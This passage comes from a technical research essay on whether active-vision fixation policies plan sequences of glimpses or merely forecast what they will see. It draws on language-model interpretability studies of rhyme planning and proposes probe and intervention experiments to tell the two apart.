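The ImageNet pictures are also still photographs, and every glimpse covers most or all of the picture at low resolution. The first glimpse already shows roughly where things are, so FoAViS seldom needs to use a look to find out where to look next. The ImageNet result fits the view of Satsangi and colleagues that myopic choices are typically good enough in static scenes, but it doesn't test changing ones. One condition of the greedy guarantee is that extra looks never hurt, but in the table they lowered accuracy. We therefore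 can't use the theorem to extend the result to other tasks.

The zero discount in FoAViS applies only to the credit for choosing looks, so it doesn't make the whole system short-sighted. The loss that trains the memory covers the answers after all four glimpses, so it favors keeping information that will be useful later. If a probe found information about the future in the memory, that information could come from this part of the training.

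### What other systems are trained to maximise

Other recent systems do train their policies on accumulated reward. *AdaGlimpse* (Pardyl, Wronka and colleagues, 2024) chooses the position of each glimpse and how far to zoom in. The reward for each look is the drop in loss it produces, as in FoAViS, but training adds up these rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, so an improvement three looks later still counts for 97% of its value. The training method, Soft Actor-Critic, trains one network (the critic) to predict the accumulated reward of a look and another (the actor) to choose looks with high predicted reward. It also rewards the actor for varying its choices.

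AdaGlimpse learned to begin with a wide view of the scene and then zoom in on details. A greedy policy would probably start the same way, because a wide view gives more information about an unseen picture than a close-up of an arbitrary spot. The wide view may also prepare for later looks, and the training would have given it credit for doing so. Retraining AdaGlimpse with a discount factor of zero would show whether the wide first view depends on that credit. If the wide view disappeared, the original policy would be non-myopic, though starting wide could still be a habit.

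Wang and colleagues train AdaptiveNN on improvements accumulated with a discount factor that the designer sets in advance. They describe a policy trained with a factor close to zero as "fully short-sighted" and say that a factor of 1 suits situations where the system can take many looks. When they asked people to tell the system's fixations from human ones, the judges were right 50–51% of the time, no better than guessing. But FoAViS reproduces several features of human gaze with no credit for later looks, so a resemblance to people isn't a reliable sign of far-sighted training.

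Researchers' descriptions of these systems suggest that the reward horizon has not been a major concern. Hassler and colleagues compare 24 active vision models by how they sample the image, what kind of memory they have, which tasks they can do and how they learn, but not by how far ahead their rewards extend. Eight have no trained policy. Several of these eight look wherever the network is most uncertain or its internal attention is strongest, which are both rules for choosing one look at a time.

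AdaptiveNN uses a prediction about later looks to decide when to stop. Its value network estimates how much further looking would improve the answer, and the system stops when the estimate falls to a set threshold. With a discount factor above zero, the estimate covers several future looks, so this arguably counts as lookahead. But the value network produces a single number and doesn't represent where any of those looks would go. The policy network chooses the next fixation without comparing possible sequences of looks.

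## The view that codes for the future are forecasts and not plans

A network can represent what it will see next without influencing where it looks, just as a train passenger can know that a river comes after the tunnel without driving the train. On the forecast view, most codes for the future in a perception system are like this. A code is any pattern in the activations that carries information about what comes later. Learning to forecast teaches a system how scenes fit together, so these codes can arise in a network that never plans.

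### A network that predicts glimpses it did not choose

Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, asked whether the brain could learn the structure of scenes by predicting what each eye movement will reveal. They trained Glimpse Prediction Networks (GPNs), which follow a path of fixations across a photograph and whose only task is to predict the content of the next glimpse.

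The path comes from DeepGazeIII, a model of human gaze, which generated ten sequences of seven fixations for each photograph. Another network, trained beforehand, turns each glimpse into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content. The researchers kept both of these networks frozen, so a GPN has no influence over where the path goes. With $e_t$ for the embedding of glimpse $t$, $f_t$ for its location and $m_{t-1}$ for the memory state after the previous glimpse, the prediction is

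$$\hat e_{t+1} = \mathrm{GPN}\big(e_t,\; S\,(f_{t+1}-f_t),\; R\,m_{t-1}\big).$$

The switches $S$ and $R$ are each 0 or 1. $S$ determines whether the network receives the direction and length of the next saccade, and $R$ determines whether it has a memory, which gives four versions of the network. Training pulls the prediction towards the embedding of the actual next glimpse and away from the embeddings of other glimpses, both in the same photograph and in different ones.

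All four versions learned which things occur together. Their predictions were much closer to other glimpses of the same scene than to glimpses of different scenes. The versions that received the saccade also learned how scenes are laid out. After a glimpse of a baseball player's upper body and a downward saccade, the prediction best matched a glimpse of an athlete's feet and the ground. Memory improved the predictions, and the improvement grew with the number of glimpses.

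The version with both memory and saccades also remembered what it had seen where. Thorat and colleagues placed glimpses from unrelated scenes along a path, so that knowledge of ordinary scenes would not help. When they simulated a return to an earlier location, the network predicted the glimpse it had received there. The GPN has nothing to plan, although a planner would also need this kind of memory.

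The researchers then compared the networks with brain scans of eight people who had viewed 515 of the same photographs. The version with memory but no saccade information matched activity in the higher visual areas better than any other model they tested. Networks with the same architecture did worse when trained to name the objects in a scene or to predict a description of it. So training a network only to forecast can produce a close match to visual cortex, although even the best models explain less than half of the variance shared by the participants.

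Someone who probed a GPN without knowing its design could easily mistake it for a planner. In the versions where researchers supply the saccade as an input, a probe could even read out the next fixation. GPNs show that forecasts can exist without planning, but not how common this is in systems that choose where to look. The paths GPNs follow also imitate those of people, who may have planned them.

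### Forecasts, habits and what-if predictions

Whether a code could serve a plan depends on what it takes as given. The simplest code is a plain forecast, which depends only on the past. If $h$ is everything the system has observed so far and $z$ is a possible next observation, a plain forecast represents

$$\Pr(z \mid h).$$

A fixed traffic camera could use this to predict the next frame. It has no actions to take into account.

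When a system moves its own gaze, what it sees next also depends on where it tends to look. A habit forecast averages over those tendencies. For a system with fixation policy $\pi$,

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(z \mid h) = \sum_f \pi(f \mid h)\,\Pr(z \mid h, f).$$

Suppose a system looks left or right equally often, and its forecast gives a 50% chance that the next glimpse will show a cup. The forecast would be the same whether the cup was on the left or the right, because it averages over the two looks, so it can't be used to choose between them. GPNs without saccade information learn a code of this type, except that they average over DeepGazeIII's looking habits rather than their own.

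Peter Dayan's successor representation, which he introduced in 1993, extends the habit forecast over many steps. For every pair of states $s$ and $s'$, it stores how often a system that starts in $s$ and follows its usual policy can expect to visit $s'$, with later visits discounted:

$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{1}\{s_{t+k}=s'\}\;\middle|\; s_t=s\right], \qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,s')\,r(s').$$

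The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the system is in $s'$ and 0 otherwise, $r(s')$ is the reward there, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of being in $s$. The system can learn $M^\pi$ gradually from experience. When it chooses, it only multiplies the stored numbers by the rewards, without simulating any sequence of looks.

This can produce behaviour that seems planned. Imagine a system that can look first at either a desk or a shelf. From the desk it always goes to a lamp, never to the drawer, and from the shelf it always goes to a book. The lamp is worth 1, the book 0.5 and the drawer nothing. Ignoring discounting, the desk is worth 1 and the shelf 0.5, so the system starts with the desk. If the lamp becomes worthless, the desk's value drops to 0 and the system switches to the shelf without first having to try the desk again.

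Now suppose the drawer also becomes worth 1. The best sequence is the desk and then the drawer, but the successor representation has recorded no visits to the drawer from the desk. It still gives the desk a value of 0, so the system chooses the book. This is lookahead, because the choice uses information about future states, but the system evaluates only the continuation it usually follows.

A planner would need a what-if prediction, which takes a candidate sequence of looks as given:

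$$\Pr(z_1,\dots,z_n \mid h, f_1,\dots,f_n).$$

This can cover sequences that the system never normally follows, such as the desk and then the drawer. The planner also has to compare candidates. If $R$ is the reward for a set of observations, the simplest version chooses

$$\arg\max_{f_1,\dots,f_n}\; \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_n} \Pr(z_1,\dots,z_n \mid h, f_1,\dots,f_n)\, R(z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

The comparison can be minimal. A network that forms one plan, predicts a poor result and revises the plan has compared two candidates, even if it never held both at once. But some comparison is necessary, because otherwise the prediction cannot affect which sequence the system follows.

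The GPNs that receive the saccade make what-if predictions, though only one step ahead and only for the saccade they are given. An engineer could build a planner around one by feeding it many possible saccades, chaining its predictions and scoring the results. The added procedure would compare the options, while the network itself would stay the same. The network might predict poorly for saccades that people rarely make, since it learned from human-like paths.

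### Prepared for later or useful anyway

Researchers have tested the difference between forecasts and plans most thoroughly in language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the objective in its basic training is only to predict the next one. Yet probes can often read later tokens from its activations. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the present prediction. With breadcrumbs, the information most useful for the present prediction is also useful later, although the model did not learn to compute it for that purpose.

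Their control relies on how training assigns credit. If $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights used at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the complete gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big].$$

The terms with $j>i$ change the computation at one position so that it helps predictions at later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read activations from earlier ones, but training no longer adjusts the earlier computation to help them. If the model performs just as well, the features learned for each position's own prediction (breadcrumbs) were enough for the later predictions too.

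The first test of the method used an artificial task in which preparation helps. At each position the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a random switch. When the switch is off, the right answer is $x_n$. When it is on, the answer is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. The efficient strategy is to compute each sine as its number arrives, before it is needed. With the switch on 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer network had an error of 0.003, while a myopically trained one had an error of 1.03, close to the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary network after its first layer. The network pre-cached the sines even with the switch on only 1% of the time, when about 90% of them are never needed.

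Ordinary text gave a different result. GPT-2, a small language model, reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, although it was not trained to compute anything for later predictions. In the larger Pythia models, the gap in loss between myopic and normal training grew with model size, up to the largest one tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. Those runs started from normally trained models, so part of the gap could come from disrupting what they had already learned.

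Even pre-caching is not planning, because a network can prepare for the future without making any choice about it. In the artificial task, the numbers are random and nothing the network does affects which ones come next. A code that exists only for later use can therefore be a forecast, or an intermediate result that a later step needs. The same is true of a memory that learns from the loss on later glimpses, as FoAViS's does. Cutting the gradient between glimpses would show how much of the memory's content is there for later use, but not whether the policy plans.

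### Rhymes that language models may or may not plan

A stricter test is whether information about a later word changes the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this when it writes rhyming couplets. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises their evidence, which concerns features, components of the activations that ideally each stand for one concept. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers injected a feature for a different word, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of 25 poems. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

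Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this kind of evidence into two causal criteria:

- Future-token encoding: the feature directly promotes a particular later token, which must rank near the top of the tokens it promotes.
- Precursor influence: suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the later one, and removes the later token from the text.

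Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes the later token but has an effect only just before the model writes that token. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both criteria. The features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last step, when cues about sound and compulsion combined to select the word.

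By these criteria, the same model did plan in some programming problems. One problem was to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which requires the index 1 near the end of the line. Suppressing an early feature for "1" made the model close the bracket where it would have written a comma, and the program failed. In other problems the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. Whether a network plans may therefore depend on the task, and may change within a task.

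In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that Qwen-3 models plan more as they get larger. They also require more evidence of planning than being able to decode a model's future output, since the later output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict even if the model plans none of it. One test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when it was correct. Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them helped models that had failed.

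The evidence was weaker for couplets, which need a longer plan. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line led the 14-billion-parameter model to use the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were much more positive. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal in such models. They also changed the rhyme by altering activations at the end of the first line. To see whether the second line prepared for its rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

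Much of the disagreement is about where the intervention takes place. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by intervening at the last word of the first line, but intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Altering the activations at the last word may only change which word the model later retrieves to rhyme with, much as editing the first line would. An effect at the line break is harder to explain this way, because the model would have to have copied the information there before writing the second line.

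Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated what a model encodes at the line break from what it uses. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the new line. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of its lines, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models still depended on the rhyme word itself, so the information at the line break was a forecast that had almost no effect on the rhyme.

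This is the best direct evidence for the forecast view, because the same probe succeeds whether or not a model uses the information. It comes from five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, so the 63% figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%), but the near-zero results for the other two models are clearly different.

Jacopin also found no sign of a plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a feature there usually made the new line start with the chosen word but didn't change the rhyme six words later. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation, because the models are far smaller and the tools for finding features differ.

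Some language models use information about a later word, and larger models do so more often, but size isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-70B fails where the smaller Gemma-3-27B succeeds. The criteria in these studies are less demanding than those for the Sokoban networks. They require a goal to shape the words before it, which is lookahead, but they don't require the model to evaluate a sequence of words or compare it with another.

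Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning develops late partly because a language model in pretraining always continues from human-written text, so its own bad choices never affect the text that follows. They expect more pressure to plan in models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output. GPNs are in the same position as a language model in pretraining, because the path continues regardless of what they predict. RAM and FoAViS, by contrast, learn from glimpses they chose themselves.

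### Four tests that tell a forecast from a plan

If a code is part of a plan, blocking it should change the present choice. Blocking a forecast could also change later choices, because the forecast may help the system interpret the next glimpse, even if the system doesn't use it to choose where to look. The experimenter should therefore measure the choice the system makes before any new observation arrives, and compare the effect with that of an equally large random change. The Sokoban networks pass a test of this kind. A successor representation would pass too, because the system's choices depend on it, so passing shows that the system looks ahead but doesn't settle whether it plans.

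Alternatives that a system considered but did not take would be evidence of comparison. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives by compressing a model's activations into a small set of codes and measuring how much information different codes share. They found that a model keeps information about correct continuations it doesn't write. The amount varies with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model. The researchers did not alter this information to see whether it affects the output, and they do not treat their measure as a direct measure of planning.

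A plain forecast can contain alternatives too, as when a weather forecast gives probabilities for both rain and sunshine. A planner would differ by tying each alternative to a particular action. If a fixation policy plans, its activations should represent separate predictions of what the system would find if it looked left and if it looked right, even when it almost always looks left. If the system forms only one plan at a time, these alternatives may appear one after another, so a single snapshot of the activations could miss them.

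Another test is to change what the system is rewarded for and see whether its choice changes before it makes any new observations. Suppose a system has examined a room and then learns that it must find a key instead of a cup. A system following a fixed habit would look around as before, while a planner could use what it already knows about the room to choose a new sequence of looks. As with the number of looks, the goal has to be an input to the system.

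The desk and drawer example shows how to make this test stricter. A successor representation can respond to a new reward if the system already follows the best route to it. The experimenter should therefore put the reward somewhere the system could reach but normally doesn't go, so that only a what-if prediction reveals the better first look. The combination of goal and layout should also be new, to rule out a trained habit.

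In the last test, the system receives the same glimpses as before, but someone else chooses the fixations. A forecast of the next glimpse is still just as useful, but the system no longer has any choices for a plan to guide. If the code is part of a plan, it should therefore weaken or change when the system loses control.

Taking control of the looks away from a system tests for planning only if the system can detect the change. A language model computes the same activations for a given text whoever wrote it, and a fixation policy computes the same memory state for the same glimpses whoever chose them. The experimenter must add an input that indicates who is choosing, and train the system in both roles so that it learns what the input means. Even without planning, the system's codes would probably differ between the roles, because it has to forecast another viewer's habits in one and can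 rely on its own in the other. The experimenter should therefore focus on predictions of what the system would see if it looked somewhere it doesn't look. The system could use these predictions to choose its next look, but they are of little use when another viewer chooses and the system is given the location of the next look.

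## Can probes and interventions find a planned look in a fixation policy?

The tests that tell a forecast from a plan require a known code for a later look. Bush and colleagues found such codes in a network that plays Sokoban. They trained probes to read future moves, watched the decoded moves develop as the network computed, and then changed the codes. Researchers could follow the same steps with a fixation policy. FoAViS is a convenient example because its 64 × 64 memory grid has the same layout as the image.

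FoAViS is useful for explaining the method, but it is unlikely to contain a plan. Its policy gets no credit for later looks, and Hassler and colleagues also stop the policy's training signal from reaching the memory, so the memory learns only from the task loss. To look for plans, it would be better to train another copy with a discount factor near 1, let the policy's signal reach the memory, and use the original as a comparison.

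### Labelling the looks to come

For each square of a Sokoban board, the probes read the direction of a future move, or "never". The natural counterpart for looking is when the system will fixate each cell of the grid. A researcher would run the system on an image until its last glimpse, then go back and label every cell $x$ at every earlier step $t$:

$$y_t(x)=\begin{cases}k & \text{if the system next fixates } x \text{ on the } k\text{th look from now,}\\ \text{never} & \text{if it does not fixate } x \text{ again.}\end{cases}$$

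Label 1 tells us nothing new, since the policy head already gives the next fixation. Evidence of looking ahead begins with label 2.

Almost all the labels will be "never". FoAViS chooses three fixations per image, so after the first glimpse at most three of the 4,096 cells have a different label, and a probe that always predicted "never" would be right for 99.9% of cells. Macro F1, the score used for Sokoban, corrects for this imbalance. But it penalizes a prediction that is one cell off as much as one on the far side of the image, even though a fixation one cell away gives almost the same glimpse.

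It would be better to make the cells compete for each later look. For the $k$th look from now, the probe gives cell $x$ the probability

$$q_k(x\mid H_t)=\frac{\exp\!\big(w_k^\top H_t(x)\big)}{\sum_{x'}\exp\!\big(w_k^\top H_t(x')\big)},$$

where $H_t(x)$ stands for the 128 numbers stored at that cell and $w_k$ is the vector that the probe learns. The same 128 weights serve every cell, so this probe is even smaller than the smallest ones for Sokoban. The researcher could then add up the probabilities within blocks of 8 × 8 cells and check how much goes to the block that contains the real fixation.

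Labels for the effects of looks may work better than labels for the looks themselves, just as probes in Sokoban decoded the boxes' routes more accurately than the agent's own. A look changes which parts of the scene the system has seen in detail, so one could label each cell by whether it will fall within the sharp part of any later glimpse. This gives the probe many more positive examples. The label also doesn't depend on the order of the looks, which would suit a network that stores which regions to cover but not when.

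### What the probe has to beat

Several simpler sources could also predict a later look, and a successful probe is evidence of something more only if it does better than they do:

- The raw glimpses. Unlike the Sokoban baseline, which saw only a small part of the board, this one should receive everything the system has seen so far, and it could be a small network instead of a linear probe.
- The present priority map. This baseline receives the policy's current score for every location and a record of past fixations. If it predicts the second look as well as the memory state does, there is no sign of a plan beyond the ranking of places.
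- A network trained on random locations. Such a network has never had a policy, so it can't contain one's plan. The researcher would give it the same glimpses and train a probe on its memory to predict where the other system will look.
- A policy trained with zero discount. It has the same architecture but received no credit for setting up later looks. If its own second look is just as easy to decode, far-sighted training didn't produce the code.

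Hassler and colleagues ran something close to the third comparison, but to measure accuracy rather than to look for plans. They made a network trained on random locations follow the fixations of a learned ImageNet policy. It classified 66.3% of images correctly, compared with 68.5% for networks trained together with their policy. The random-location network therefore uses the same sequence of looks somewhat less well, so a small advantage for the other system's memory could come from better features rather than a plan.

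Habits of movement can help a probe too. In all the FoAViS policies, the most common change of direction between one look and the next is an exact reversal. Hassler and colleagues attribute this mostly to the borders of the image, since a long jump to one side leaves little room to continue. A probe that reads the next fixation could therefore predict the one after it from this tendency to reverse, so the baseline with the priority map should also receive the next fixation.

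The researcher can express the advantage of the memory over the map as a difference in log probability, averaged over new images:

$$G_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log q_k\big(f_{t+k}\mid H_t,P_t\big)-\log q_k\big(f_{t+k}\mid P_t\big)\Big],$$

where $P_t$ is the priority map together with the past fixations and the next one. If both probes were perfect, $G_k$ would be the information that the memory holds about the later look beyond what the map already gives. The policy head computes the map from the memory, so the memory always contains it in some form. But a linear probe may fail to reproduce the head's calculation, so the probe on the memory should receive the map as well.

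RAM produces no priority map, only a location, so a researcher would have to construct one. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, built a simple one for people searching for a known shape. It scores each item $i$ by

$$F(i)=w_S S(i)+w_G G(i)+w_H H(i),$$

where $S$ is how much the item stands out, $G$ is how well it matches the target, and $H$ reflects where earlier targets appeared. They fitted the weights to the first fixations of 333 people. Past target locations received the largest weight, 2.09, and the match to the target received 1.34, while standing out received almost none. The formula has no term for later looks, which makes it a suitable baseline, but it would need new weights for each artificial system.

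The history term is easy to leave out, and it can make a policy seem to look ahead. Zhang and Cao gave a simulated robot a similar memory of past destinations. When 70% of destinations had appeared on the left, the robot drifted an average of 39 pixels to the left before the next destination was visible. A probe could predict this drift, but the robot had kept only a running average of where destinations had been.

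### A ranking that resembles a plan

Suppose four places, A to D, have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and a policy always goes to the highest-scoring place it hasn't visited. It will look at A, B, C and D in that order. A probe on the first map predicts the third look perfectly, because that look goes to the place with the third-highest score. But the policy hasn't planned the look, since it hasn't compared sequences and nothing in it represents C as a third look.

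Some published models of search work this way. *Learning how*, which models how people learn where targets appear in repeated displays, describes earlier models that give every location an activation value, with the implicit assumption that search proceeds from the highest value down. Its own model fixates the item with the highest activation and, if that isn't the target, removes the item from the input before choosing again. The model in *Look twice* adds four maps and fixates the maximum of the sum. Two of the maps, for similarity to the target and for visual salience, stay fixed throughout the search, so they influence the order of looks from the start.

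In a trained network, the scores change after each glimpse, so the first map predicts the third look less accurately, but a probe can still do well by using the ranking. A place's label counting down from 3 to 2 to 1 as the system looks around does not show planning either, because C moves up the ranking in the same way.

Overlapping glimpses can make the second-ranked place differ from the planned second look. If B is so close to A that a look at A also shows B in detail, the system has nothing more to learn at B after looking at A. Both a planner and a system that re-ranks places after every glimpse will then go to C. Before the first look, however, the ranking still has B in second place, while a planner that predicts what A will reveal should already have C as its second look.

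If a probe that reads one grid cell at a time can pick out C before the first look, the network has probably computed which places that look will make redundant. The probe can't compute this itself, because it doesn't have access to A's score when it reads C. The researcher should train the probe on overlapping scenes as well as ordinary ones. Otherwise it might learn to read the ranking even if the network also contained a plan. The comparison with a network trained on random locations matters here too, since ordinary image features might indicate that B is next to something more interesting.

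This is about as close as probes can come to the second Sokoban step, in which decoded plans changed when a route turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues also found connected plans in levels with five or six boxes, although their agent had trained on levels with four. A similar test of a fixation policy would use scenes with more places worth looking at than the training images had. Even if a probe could decode planned looks in those scenes, only an intervention could show whether the policy uses that information.

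### Suppressing the code for a second look

The row of four cells, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 and looks that each cover two neighbours, makes a good test for an intervention. With two looks, there are six sequences worth considering:

| First look | Second look | Chance of finding the target | Uses the right-hand pair second |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Left | Right | 1.0 | Yes |
| Right | Left | 1.0 | No |
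| Left | Middle | 0.8 | No |
| Right | Middle | 0.8 | No |
| Middle | Left | 0.8 | No |
| Middle | Right | 0.8 | Yes |

A planner will choose one of the top two sequences. The researcher runs the system without interfering, finds trials in which it looks left and then right, and rewinds to the moment before the first look. The researcher then suppresses the code for a second look at the right-hand pair. This removes the sequence the planner was about to follow, but looking right and then left is still available and just as good, so the planner should look right first.

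This prediction is unusual because suppressing a code for the right should make the system look right sooner. If the code only measured how worthwhile the right-hand pair is, suppressing it should make an early look there less likely.

A policy that ranks places only by their immediate value starts in the middle. It should still start there after the suppression, though its second look might change.

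Such a policy already differs from a planner in its first look, so the intervention is more useful for telling a planner from a trained habit. Suppose training has given the two ends high scores whenever there are two looks. This policy may also go left and then right, and a probe could read both looks in advance. But if the researcher suppresses the code for a second look on the right, the policy should still start on the left instead of going right first. A network that had stored "left, then right" as a fixed route should do the same.

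The vector to subtract must not directly lower the score of a first look at the right-hand pair. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the probe vectors for the next look and the one after it, the researcher can remove the part they share:

$$u=w_2-\frac{w_1^\top w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert^2}\,w_1,\qquad H'_t(x)=H_t(x)-\alpha\,u.$$

The change applies only to the grid cells where the right-hand pair lies, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Because $w_1^\top u=0$, the probe's reading for the next look stays the same. The policy head isn't linear, so it might still respond to the change directly, but this is less likely than if the researcher subtracted $w_2$ itself.

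When a policy converts scores into probabilities, its choices can seem to shift for no interesting reason. Suppose a ranking policy scores the left, middle and right pairs at 2, 1 and 2, which gives them probabilities of 42%, 16% and 42%. If an edit lowers the right's score to 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The middle has gained, although nothing about it has changed. The researcher can avoid this problem by comparing two places outside the edited area:

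$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{left})}{\pi(\text{middle})}=s(\text{left})-s(\text{middle}).$$

The score for the right, $s(\text{right})$, does not appear in this formula, so lowering it can't change the ratio. If the ratio changes, the edit has affected how the system scores other places. If the system is a planner, the probability of a first look at the right should also rise.

The researcher could also make the opposite edit, adding the code for looking right second in trials where the system was about to look right and then left. A planner that treats this second look as settled should now look left first, because the left-hand pair covers what the right will miss. If the code only marks priority, adding it would instead pull the first look towards the right.

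Vectors from untrained probes would again show how much any large disturbance changes the choice. Another control is to repeat the edit when the system has only one look. A planner that receives the number of looks as an input should then go to the middle, and editing any code for a second look should not change that. The code might still be present, but that alone would not count against planning. Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban network formed box routes even in levels without a player, though in some of them it later lost the routes.

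The test could miss a real planner if the network stores only which places to cover, not their order. Suppressing "right" would then remove both perfect sequences, leaving sequences with at most a 0.8 chance of success. The first look might stay on the left or move to the middle. To make the order worth storing, the researcher could make the left-hand pair more likely than the right-hand pair and reward speed.

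FoAViS has a more basic limitation because its policy head is a short stack of convolutions, which mostly combine neighbouring cells. An edit at one end of the image may therefore be unable to affect the score at the other end, whatever the memory contains. The researcher would have to place the pairs close together or use a policy head with long-range connections.

### How looks differ from moves in a game

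Unlike a push in Sokoban, a look doesn't change the scene, so a bad one usually only wastes one of the available looks. Experiments on looking therefore need to limit the number of looks and use scenes where a poor first look hurts performance.

The result of a look is also uncertain, which limits what a probe can find. In the arrow picture, each corner is equally likely to be the second look until the system has seen the arrow, so before then no probe could correctly predict the second look more than 25% of the time on average, even if the system had a complete plan.

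Giving the probe the result of the first look as well doesn't solve this, because the arrow is then enough to predict the next fixation without the memory. A harder version could replace the arrow with a coloured dot and include, in an earlier glimpse, a legend matching each colour to a corner. The memory would then improve the prediction, but it would need to hold the legend even if the system worked out where to look only after seeing the dot.

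Probes are therefore poorly suited to plans that depend on what a look reveals. Researchers can more easily start with searches like the four-cell one, using only trials in which the first look finds nothing, so that the best second look is fixed in advance. The result covers only the simplest kind of plan. For plans with branches, the researcher could save the system's state before the first look, replay from there with different results for that look, and check whether editing a branch changes the first look as the altered branch requires.

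Random choice creates a similar problem. FoAViS draws its fixations at random during training, but Hassler and colleagues take the highest-scoring location when they test it. A memory state can't contain the outcome of a draw that hasn't happened. If each draw picks the preferred location 60% of the time, and the draws are independent, the next two looks will both match the system's preferences in only 36% of runs. Researchers should either use the highest-scoring location or run the system many times from the same state and train the probe on the distribution of later looks.

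Scenes also seldom have one best sequence of looks, as the differences between separately trained copies of FoAViS suggest. A planner might make its first look before it has chosen among several good second looks. Researchers could select scenes where one sequence is clearly better than the rest, but, as with the chess puzzles, the results would not show how often the system plans in ordinary scenes.

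### Extra time without extra information

To imitate the Sokoban agent's thinking steps in a fixation policy, the researcher can feed in the last glimpse again without using up a look. The features $F_t$ stay the same, and the memory goes through additional updates:

$$H_t^{(j+1)}=\mathrm{LSTM}\big(H_t^{(j)},F_t\big),\qquad H_t^{(0)}=H_t.$$

A blank glimpse, with zeros in place of the features, would also work. But a network may respond to a repeated glimpse as if it were new evidence, or to a blank one as if part of the scene were empty. Training should therefore include occasional repeats and blanks, so that the network's response to them isn't just a reaction to unfamiliar input.

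In FoAViS, these extra steps could achieve very little. Its memory updates each grid cell separately, and the network that encodes the glimpse gets no input from the memory, so information can't pass from one cell to another between glimpses. A fair test would need a memory whose cells exchange information, such as the Sokoban network's ConvLSTM.

Better accuracy after extra steps would be weak evidence of planning, as it was for Sokoban. Where the policy looks first is more informative. If it gets two looks at the four cells and needs time to plan, it might start in the middle when it has to choose at once, but at one end after a few repeated glimpses. The probe should also predict the second look better over those same steps. If the policy gets only one look, the middle is the best choice, and extra time should make no difference.

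### Upcoming looks in trained search models

When the memory is a single list of numbers, as in RAM, a probe needs separate weights for each possible location. With 256 numbers in memory and a 10 × 10 grid of locations, the probe has 25,600 weights, compared with 128 for FoAViS. A probe this large can more easily learn accidental patterns, so the researcher should also train it on shuffled labels to see how well it does when the labels have no real relationship to the memory.

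Pourrahimi, Rish and Bashivan (2025), in *A Goal-driven Model of Visual Search in Natural Scenes Replicates Human Behavior*, used linear probes to recover a map from this kind of memory. The map shows how similar each part of a photograph is to the object the system is searching for. The system first receives a picture of an object, such as a chair, and then searches the photograph for another object of the same category. A transformer combines the glimpses, and a small policy network chooses among the locations of a 10 × 10 grid.

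These results would help someone design an intervention. Probes trained for one location also worked for nearby ones, but less well as the distance increased. This suggests that neighbouring locations have similar codes, so an edit aimed at one place would probably change the places around it too. Probes for the image-fixed map worked at different steps of the search. The code for a smaller map centred on the current fixation changed from step to step, especially between the first and the second, so a probe trained on that map after one glimpse might fail after the next even though the information was still there.

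The maps show how promising each place is now, so decoding them isn't the same as decoding a later look. Pourrahimi and colleagues also found that the probability of fixating a place rises until the system looks there, then falls sharply, much as the scores in FoAViS do. A ranking of places by their current promise is enough to explain the rise.

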